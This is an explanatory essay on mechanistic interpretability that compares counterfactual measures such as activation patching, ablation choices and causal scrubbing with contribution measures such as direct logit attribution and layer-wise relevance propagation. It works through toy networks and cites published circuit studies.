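# Measuring how a neural network's output depends on its internal parts

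## What does it mean for an output to depend on a part of the network?

Interpretability is the field of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network turns numbers that encode an input into numbers that encode an answer. It multiplies the input numbers by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products, applies a few simple functions, and repeats these steps many times. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies the steps of this calculation. A large language model has far too many parts to study one by one, so researchers score each part by how much some output depends on it and study the high-scoring parts closely. "Depends" has more than one meaning, and a part can score high under one meaning and zero under another.

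### The network as a causal graph

Most of these scores treat the network as a causal graph. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the usual picture. In this picture, each internal part is a node, and an edge runs from one part to another when the first part's result enters the second part's calculation. The graph is complete, meaning that it fully accounts for how any valid input becomes an output. Below, a component is any internal part that can have a score.

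A researcher can read the value of every component during a run, and can also overwrite that value and let the rest of the calculation continue. Few sciences allow this kind of access. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) contrasts networks with weather and brains, whose smallest variables nobody can measure and manipulate with perfect precision. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the same point and adds that this access has not brought understanding, since someone can know every weight and still have no idea what algorithm the network runs. The difficulty in measuring dependence is therefore in deciding which comparison of numbers should count as dependence, rather than in obtaining the numbers.

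Most of the research concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token position the network keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a running sum. It starts as an encoding e of the token, and each layer adds the output A of its attention heads and then the output M of its MLP block, so that after n layers the stream is

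e + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ).

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, a fixed rescaling can approximate this step. It changes the weight of each term, but the formula is still a sum.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a weight for each position, takes the weighted average of vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, adds constants, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the block's neurons. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function was ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers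 unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The small examples below use no other nonlinear function.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons awkward units of explanation. Researchers therefore also score learned features, which are usually directions in the space of a component's values. A common way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in this field use "feature" sometimes for the thing inside the network and sometimes for what that thing represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Scores of the kind discussed here apply only to the thing inside the network, because a researcher can overwrite its value.

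The same network can be represented by many graphs, depending on whether the nodes are whole layers, heads, neurons or features. A circuit is a subset of a graph's nodes and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour.

### The logit difference

We also have to specify which part of the output we want to explain. At each position, a language model produces one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers commonly pick two tokens and try to explain the difference between their logits. In Mueller's example, the input is "The manager", the correct continuation is "is" and the incorrect one is "are". If the logit of "is" were 5 and the logit of "are" were 3, the logit difference would be 2. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to e raised to the difference between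 their logits, so the model would give "is" about 7.4 times the probability of "are".

A component that raises both logits by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. This suits a researcher studying how the model handles singular and plural rather than how it predicts that a verb comes next. But a component that raises the logits of verbs relative to those of nouns may be necessary for the model to answer "is" and still score zero. Mueller notes that researchers can track the logit of the correct token alone when there is no clear wrong answer.

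The choice of target can change which parts appear in a circuit, as Mueller found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had explained why the model continues numbered lists correctly, using a logit difference as the target. Its circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller used the same method but made the value of that feature the target. The new circuit included detectors for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences, some of which were absent from the first circuit. This is one circuit in one small model, but it shows that a claim about dependence is incomplete unless it specifies the output.

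### Information, influence and taking part

Even with the output fixed, people who say that it depends on a component may have any of three claims in mind: that the component carries information about the output, that changing the component changes the output, or that the component took part in producing the output. A toy network separates them. Let the input x be 1, 2 or 3, and let there be three components,

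p = x, q = x, r = ReLU(x − 10),

with the output y = 2p + r. Nothing uses q. On the input 3, the components have the values p = 3, q = 3 and r = 0, and y is 6.

Component q carries complete information about the output, because doubling q gives y. But overwriting q with any number leaves y at 6. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a component's value, tests whether the component carries such information. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe as evidence of what one can decode. If a probe flags deceptive reasoning, for instance, they would still want targeted interventions to check for a false alarm.

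Component r is the opposite case. Its value is 0 on all three inputs, so it carries no information about y, but setting r to 7 raises y from 6 to 13. Changing r therefore changes the output, even though r contributed nothing in the original run and the whole 6 came through p. All three claims are true of p, and cases like this may be why people treat them as one.

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that a cause is something whose absence would have made a difference. Mueller takes the standard formulation from David Lewis (1973): an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Lewis later observed that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. A component can help produce an output even if changing it makes no difference, for example because a second active component would have been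 enough alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The example of r does not contradict Lewis's claim that dependence is sufficient, at least on a natural reading, because his test removes something that happened, whereas writing 7 into r adds something that did not.

Williams and colleagues hold that an explanation of a network must identify internal components and show that they play well-defined causal roles in producing its behaviour. There are two broad ways to try to show this. Counterfactual measures directly test whether changing a component changes the output, by comparing the output of the actual run with the output after the change. Activation patching, the best-known of these methods, takes the component's new value from a run on a different input. Contribution measures split the output of an unaltered run into shares that the components passed on, which bears directly on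 whether a component took part.

### Extensional and intensional

Logic and computer science distinguish between extensional and intensional views of a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012), an entry on a formal notation for functions, compares two short programs. One adds 1 to a number, and the other adds 2 and then subtracts 1. Both return the same output for every number. Given 5, for example, both return 6, but only the second computes 7 along the way. On the extensional view, a function is a table of inputs and outputs, so the two programs compute the same function. On the intensional view, a function is a rule for getting from input to output, so they arguably compute different functions.

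A description is extensional if it depends only on which output each input produces, and intensional if it depends on how the output is computed. Mukund (2004) points out in lecture notes on programming that programmers need intensional descriptions to tell efficient sorting algorithms from inefficient ones, because all sorting algorithms produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, an essay on a method for testing explanations of networks, applies this distinction to interpretability, using the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort as an example. Quicksort picks an element and divides the rest of the list into smaller and larger items, while Mergesort halves the list, sorts the halves and merges them. They produce identical results through different steps. The essay also cautions that extensional equivalence is always relative to a set of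 inputs. In the toy network, y = 2p + r and y = 2p agree when x is 1, 2 or 3, but at x = 11 they give 23 and 22.

Not everyone uses "intensional" this way, however. In the philosophy of language, two functions are intensionally equivalent if they agree in every possible world. Arithmetic presumably does not vary between worlds, so "add 1" and "add 2, subtract 1" are also intensionally equivalent. Philosophers of language would call the difference between them "hyperintensional". In interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same distinction in other terms. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

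Here "intensional" has the programmer's meaning and applies to scores. A score is intensional if it depends on how the network computed its output in the actual run, as contribution measures do. Counterfactual measures are extensional only with respect to the computation downstream of the component. A researcher has to change a component inside the network to calculate them, and two networks with identical outputs may respond differently to that change. For a fixed input, everything after the component is a function from the component's value to the output, and a counterfactual measure compares this function's result at the actual value with its result at a replacement value. Suppose the component's value is 5 and the rest of the network either adds 1, or adds 2 and then subtracts 1. Both versions give the same output for every replacement value, so no counterfactual score for that component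 can distinguish them.

### False negatives and false positives

A score is a false negative if it is low for a component that takes part in producing the output, and a false positive if it is high for a component that does not. Both definitions depend on what counts as taking part, so calling a score wrong means little until that is defined.

Suppose a researcher scores r by changing its value from 0 to 7 and recording the change in y, which is also 7. This score is a false positive if taking part means passing a non-zero amount to the output in the actual run, but it is correct if taking part means having a value that could alter the output. Someone might also hold that r being 0 was one of the causes of y being exactly 6, much as a lack of rain can be a cause of a drought. The network and the measurement are the same under all three interpretations.

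Whoever builds an artificial example determines which explanation of it is correct. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests its method on synthetic graphs, one of which adds four digits in a known order. A hypothesis with a materially different order is therefore wrong, and the method fails if it accepts one. Trained networks come with no known correct explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, name the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation as one of the field's central obstacles. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggest that the problem goes beyond imprecise definitions. In those experiments, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit admitted several interpretations, and several different algorithms passed tests of causal agreement with the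 same network.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that a model's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. If they are right, a standard exists in principle, but that alone would not help a researcher choose between two rival circuits without independent access to the ideal explanation. The problem is smaller in a network that can be worked through on paper, because every step is visible and only the choice of standard is unsettled.

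### Two small networks

The following sections use two such networks. Each has a single ReLU and two inputs, a and b, which can be 0 or 1. The OR network computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and the AND network computes y = ReLU(a + b − 1). For example, when both inputs are 1, the OR network gives 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 − 0 = 1, and the AND network gives ReLU(1) = 1.

| a | b | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
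| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The OR network outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and the AND network outputs 1 only when both are. Here a and b are inputs, but they can also stand for two components in the middle of a larger network, such as two attention heads whose values are 0 or 1.

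## How do counterfactual measures score a component?

Counterfactual measures turn Lewis's definition of causal dependence into a subtraction. A normal run of the network already gives the component's value and the output, so only the other half of the definition, what would have happened had the cause not occurred, needs an experiment. Mueller notes that David Hume gave a similar account in 1748, describing a cause as an object without which a second object would never have existed.

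A component's value is a number or a list of numbers, however, rather than an event that occurs or fails to occur. "Had not occurred" therefore has to become "had been something else", and the researcher has to choose what. The output is also a number, so the result is an amount rather than a yes or no. For an input x and a component whose normal value is a, the score is

score = y(x) − y(x; do(a = a′)),

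where a′ is the replacement value. The do() notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It means that the researcher overwrites the value: everything before the component stays the same, and the network recomputes everything after it.

In the earlier toy network, y = 2p + r, an input of 3 gives p = 3 and y = 6. Changing p to 1 gives y = 2 and a score of 4, while changing p to 0 gives y = 0 and a score of 6. Both scores are correct, so a score means little unless the replacement value is also reported.

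### Activation patching, step by step

For activation patching, Mueller pairs "The manager" with a second input, "The managers", which should continue with "are". To score one attention head, a researcher would:

1. run the model on "The managers" and save the head's value;
2. run the model on "The manager" and record the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are";
3. run the model on "The manager" again, overwriting the head's value with the saved one;
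4. subtract the new logit difference from the old one.

Suppose the logit difference is 2 for "The manager", −2 for "The managers" and 0.5 in the patched run. The head's score is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The two unpatched runs differ by 4, so patching this one head moves the output 37.5% (1.5/4) of the way from the first to the second. Scoring each further component takes another patched run, unless the scores are estimated from gradients, as in attribution patching.

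The choice of second input determines which components can get a nonzero score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that handle the language. Components with the same activations on both prompts score zero, no matter how much the answer depends on them.

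### Total, direct and indirect effects

A change in the input can reach the output through the patched component or around it. Let c be a cause, let m(c) be something c affects, and let the output be y = f(c, m(c)). If c changes to c′, there are three effects to calculate:

- total effect = f(c, m(c)) − f(c′, m(c′))
- direct effect = f(c, m(c)) − f(c′, m(c))
- indirect effect = f(c, m(c)) − f(c, m(c′))

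To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes c but holds m at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves c alone and gives m the value it would have had if c had changed. In activation patching, c is the input and m is the component, so Mueller equates the patching score with the indirect effect.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when the output is the sum of the two routes' contributions. If m = c and y = c + m, changing c from 3 to 0 has a total effect of 6, a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of 3. The effects don't add up in the AND network, where m = c and y = ReLU(c + m − 1). Changing c from 1 to 0 has a total effect of 1, a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 1, because cutting either route reduces the output to 0.

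The same formulas apply when c is a component and m is a later one. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish a component that affects the output only through a later component from one that also affects it directly. Let m = c again, with c = 3, and compare the networks y = 2m and y = c + m. Patching c to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0 in both.

Path patching distinguishes these cases by sending the altered value along only one route. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as an intervention that leaves the rest of the network untouched. If the researcher sends 0 only along the direct route from c to the output, y = c + m falls from 6 to 3. y = 2m has no such route, so its output doesn't change.

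Because a transformer's residual stream is a sum, a researcher can swap one head's term in the sum that a single later component receives and leave the sum unchanged for every other component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this ablating an edge rather than a node. Isolating longer routes requires a separate copy of the calculation for every path from input to output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the idea into a general way of stating which routes matter.

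Whether a route counts as direct also depends on which components a study treats as nodes. Miller and colleagues explain that one well-known study treated only attention heads as nodes, so it still counted a route from one head through an MLP block to another head as direct.

### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers use several kinds of replacement value, and each corresponds to a different question.

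| Method | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What changes if the component passes on nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a dataset | What changes if the component no longer varies between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random input from the dataset | What changes if the component carries information about some other input? |
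| Paired input | Its value on a chosen second input | Does the component carry the difference between these two inputs? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the network do without this component's information about the input? |

Terminology varies: Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for paired inputs as well.

A tiny network shows how much scores can differ between ablation methods. Let a be 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and let y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), which is 1 on every input. The average of a is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both lower y to 0, and the score for a is 1. Resample ablation replaces a with its value on another input, which is also 1 or −1, so y stays at 1 and the score is 0. The output depends on a being nonzero, but not on which input the network received.

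Miller and colleagues found a similar case in a transformer that a program called Tracr had compiled from written code, so its algorithm was known in advance. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information but resample ablation preserves it, so the connection belongs in the correct circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and redefined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search. All three methods then recovered it perfectly.

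A common objection to zeros and averages is that the component may never have these values in practice, like the 0 in the tiny network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this as the argument for using values from real inputs. But a value from a real input can still be inconsistent with the other values in the run. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later components use. Spoofing inserts false information, so later components respond as if to a different input, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance.

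They solve this by searching for the constant a\* that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the normal output. No method that picks its replacement without regard to the input can do less damage on average, because its average damage is an average over the constants it draws from, and none of those constants does less damage than a\*.

Li and Janson tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". For the median component of GPT-2 small, an early language model, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the score that these three methods gave a typical component came from spoofing. Resampling apparently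 did more damage than averaging, although it is supposed to be more realistic. Optimal ablation gave results close to those from paired inputs, with 88.9% as much damage for the median component.

Unlike pairing, optimal ablation does not need a hand-made partner for every input, which is a practical advantage. But it can still cause spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value of a component might carry information about the input to later components, in which case even the best constant passes on slightly wrong information.

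### Noising and denoising

A researcher with two inputs also has to choose which run to alter. Heimersheim and Nanda call the input that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted". In noising, the researcher puts a value from the corrupted run into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, the researcher does the reverse and checks whether the behaviour returns.

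The AND network y = ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 in the clean run, where a = b = 1, and 0 in the corrupted run, where a = b = 0.

- Noising a gives ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so the output falls by 1. Noising b does the same.
- Denoising a gives ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the output rises by 0. Denoising b does the same.

Each input therefore scores 1 under noising and 0 under denoising. The noising scores add up to 2 and the denoising scores to 0, but the output is 1, so neither pair can be read as shares of the output. Both pairs are still correct under Heimersheim and Nanda's interpretation. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and both inputs are. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore it, and neither input is sufficient alone.

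The pattern reverses in the OR network, so using only one direction everywhere will miss some components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes running both directions and using the results to sort parts of a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates.

Denoising can also miss a component that the output depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". A researcher who used only denoising might therefore conclude that the neuron produces the answer alone, whereas noising identifies both components.

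### From single components to circuits

The same operations work on sets of components. To test a circuit C, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how well the remaining network performs. Call this performance F(C), and let M be the whole model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used three criteria to judge a circuit of 26 attention heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Niels and Iván, in the essay *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, state them as follows:

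- **Faithfulness:** |F(C) − F(M)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C, so the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the rest of C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every component matters in at least some situation.

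A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues checked completeness on a sample of them. They concluded that the criteria supported their circuit but also pointed to gaps in the explanation.

Other researchers calculate faithfulness and completeness differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), where ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. It measures completeness by ablating the circuit itself and checking whether any performance remains. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

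The criteria of Wang and colleagues can give strange results even in tiny examples. Niels and Iván imagine three components whose values are added to form the output. Component A does the whole task, the second always outputs −1, and the third always outputs +1. The constants cancel, so performance is 1 when both or neither are present and 0 when only one is. Under zero ablation, the circuit {A, −1, +1} is faithful, complete and minimal, because removing any one component ruins its performance. But {A} also meets all three criteria. The circuit {A, −1} is incomplete, yet removing −1 makes it complete.

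Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely a researcher divides it into components. If the two constants are merged into one component that always outputs 0, removing it changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Niels and Iván suggest testing minimality on groups of components instead of one at a time. Resample ablation would also avoid this particular problem, since a constant component has the same value on every input.

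None of the three criteria tests whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. However, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. The gap was 5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. A component may therefore score high under ablation because the model needs it for almost every task.

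### Causal scrubbing

The circuit criteria cover which components matter, but not what each one does. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests claims about both together. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about what each important component represents. The hypothesis implies that certain values are interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them and checks whether the model still performs as well.

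Miller and colleagues give the example of a component hypothesized to detect whether the input is even. Suppose the input is 4. The researcher replaces the component's value with its value on another even number, such as 10, and replaces everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis with values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. If the component instead detects multiples of 4, its value on 10 will differ from its value on 4, and the output will probably change. When a component feeds several later ones, the researcher can replace its value separately along each route.

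Researchers then repeat this over many inputs and compare the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, before and after. The usual summary is the share of loss recovered,

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L_random is the loss when outputs have no connection to the correct answers. If the model's loss is 0.2, the random loss is 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the hypothesis recovers −0.8/−1.0, or 80%.

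This test is demanding, although it can still accept some wrong hypotheses. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that hold up under mean ablation but are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards. Even the requirement to resample the unimportant parts was much harder to meet than mean ablation. The paper also reports that patching from a paired input made good scores much easier to obtain but led to less satisfying circuits. This makes sense because anything the two inputs share can pass through the ablated components.

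### How much the scores change with the method

Miller and colleagues list six choices in testing a circuit, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate nodes or edges. The seven earlier studies they compared all used different combinations. Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, using mean ablation on nodes at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, also at particular positions, the median recovery was well over 100%. Other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

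The score even depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%, while dividing first gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit by dividing first. The scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even if the circuit behaves unlike the model on many prompts.

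Some of these differences arise because the methods test different things. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that for granted. The replacement values can strongly affect the score, as they did for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and ablating the whole model with averages gives roughly that. With paired inputs, the circuit scored 0% because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. But differences in what the methods test cannot explain why the order of averaging matters, or why the IOI circuit's score kept rising as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to calculate the mean.

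Later studies found equally large changes in newer circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the connections shared by every circuit they compared, and rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits that were found using paired inputs and that complete the documentation of a Python function. Under mean ablation, these circuits scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

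Some results stay the same whichever replacement values the researcher uses. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a task in which the model has to learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the relevant heads with zeros, averages or values specific to each prompt always reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that other results vary partly because scores seem to become more sensitive to the replacement values as the researcher ablates more of the network. Removing a few heads leaves most of the calculation intact, whereas a faithfulness test on a small circuit replaces nearly everything else, so most of the circuit's input consists of replacement values.

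## How can dependence be read off the actual computation?

Contribution measures do not overwrite any component, so they do not need a replacement value. In the toy network y = 2p + r, with p = 3 and r = 0, component p gets the whole output of 6 and r gets 0. The researcher still has to decide which routes to the output count, and how to divide the result of a step that does something other than add.

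### Production and dependence

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations between events. One is dependence, as in Lewis's definition, where the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, where the cause helps bring about the effect.

Hall discusses a case in which heavy rain falls on a forest in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and lightning starts a fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May, so the June fire would not have happened. The June fire depends on the rain, but the rain did not produce it. A cause can also produce an effect that does not depend on it, because a backup would have brought about the effect anyway.

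According to Hall, three principles hold for production:

- **Transitivity:** if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e.
- **Locality:** an unbroken chain of intermediate events connects a cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness:** the causal structure of a process depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on what else was waiting to happen.

Dependence does not obey all of these. In an example that Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder rolling and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder rolling, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved. Hall allows omissions to be causes in the sense of dependence but not in the sense of production.

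Contribution measures resemble production in that they use only the weights and the values of the actual run, pass shares along the network's connections, and give nothing to a component that passed on 0. The match is loose, since Hall's relation either holds or doesn't, while a share is an amount and can be negative. Hall is also much more confident that production and dependence differ than that his own analysis of production is right, so the philosophy does not supply a formula. Some philosophers would not accept two separate relations. In *Causal Reality*, Strevens proposes a single kind of causal "stuff" and two levels of discourse about it.

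### Direct logit attribution

The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which contains a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The stream is a sum of terms from the model's components, so a researcher can multiply each term by the matrix separately to get that component's share of every logit, a method called direct logit attribution (DLA). To explain the difference between two tokens' logits, the researcher subtracts one token's weights from the other's and multiplies each term by the result.

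Suppose the stream has only two numbers, with weights (1, 1) for "is" and (0, 1) for "are". The difference between the two sets of weights is (1, 0), so only the first number in each term affects the logit difference.

| Component | Adds to the stream | Share of "is" | Share of "are" | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token encoding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
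| MLP block | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | (2, 3) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The MLP block raises both logits, but it raises "are" more, so its share of the difference is negative. In a real transformer, the shares still add up to the logit difference if the researcher holds the final rescaling of the stream at its value from the actual run.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses DLA to study the mistakes GPT-2 small makes when predicting the third letter of an acronym, many of which occurred when that letter was A or S. The researchers calculated every attention head's share on prompts that the model got wrong, and traced the mistakes mainly to one head, which they had already found to be important for the task.

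DLA counts only a component's direct effect on the output. It leaves out whatever later components do with that component's output, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. In the earlier "Nobel Peace Prize" example, the head that copies "Nobel" could have a share of 0 even though a later neuron depends on the word.

With the rescaling fixed, a component's share under direct logit attribution (DLA) equals its direct effect under zero ablation. DLA and counterfactual measures therefore agree on a single sum, but they differ when later components respond to the ablation.

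### When a later component erases an earlier one

Let a = 3, b = −a and c = 2, and let the output be y = a + b + c, so y = 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. The direct contribution of a is 3, which is more than the whole output. But if a researcher sets a to 0, b also becomes 0, and y is still 2.

Whether the score of 3 is a false positive depends on what "taking part" means. The score is correct if it means adding a non-zero amount to the final sum in the actual run, because the sum contained a 3 from a. The score is a false positive if taking part means that the output would have been different without the component, or if it means passing on a non-zero amount over all routes combined, since a passes on 3 directly and −3 through b, which cancel. This last definition involves no intervention, so the disagreement is partly about which routes to count.

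Erasure may be useful to a real network. A transformer has many more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues therefore speculated in 2021 that some components free up space by removing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak and colleagues found a case of this in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. They measured how much of a component's output was still in the stream with the projection ratio,

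(s · w) / |w|²,

where w is what the component wrote and s is the stream at some later point. If w = (2, 0) and s = (0.5, 3), the ratio is 1/4, so a quarter of the output remains.

For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output. Janiak and colleagues then hid the first head's output from the value inputs of these six heads, which determine what a head copies. The ratio stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12, so the six heads were mostly responding to the first head's output.

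The erasure also affected DLA. Across a sample of ordinary text, the first head's share of the logit difference between the model's top two predictions correlated at −0.70 with the erasing heads' combined share. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's share.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which DLA gave the first head a substantial share. One was about something in a cupboard, either on the top or on the "bottom", and DLA indicated that the head favoured "bottom" over "top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its share hardly changed, whereas the same replacement greatly changed the shares of four other heads that scored highly on these prompts. The researchers concluded that the first head did not directly contribute to the predictions.

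That conclusion holds if contributing means using the prompt to choose the answer. If it means adding to the final sum, the head's share is still correct, as a constant's would be. The prompt test alone also cannot distinguish erasure from a constant preference for "bottom" that nothing removes. The projection ratios and the negative correlation are better evidence for erasure, although they concern one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious shares can average out, and checking DLA against activation patching.

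### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, counts indirect routes as well. It starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, dividing each component's share (its "relevance") among the components that fed into it. Its conservation rule requires the shares in each layer to add up to the output. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the usual rule for a step that adds weighted inputs:

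Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the share of a later component j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that component i added to j's value, which is i's value multiplied by the connecting weight. If i supplied 3 of j's total of 4, it gets three quarters of j's share. Researchers add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For functions that act on one number at a time, such as ReLU, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the identity rule, under which the input gets the same share as the output.

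In the erasure example, a, b and c first get 3, −3 and 2. LRP then passes b's −3 back to a, so a gets 3 − 3 = 0, the same score as under zero ablation, although LRP removed nothing. You et al. note that LRP matches the effect of removing an input whenever the network is purely linear. The false positive for a therefore comes from DLA counting only direct routes, not from reading shares off an unaltered run.

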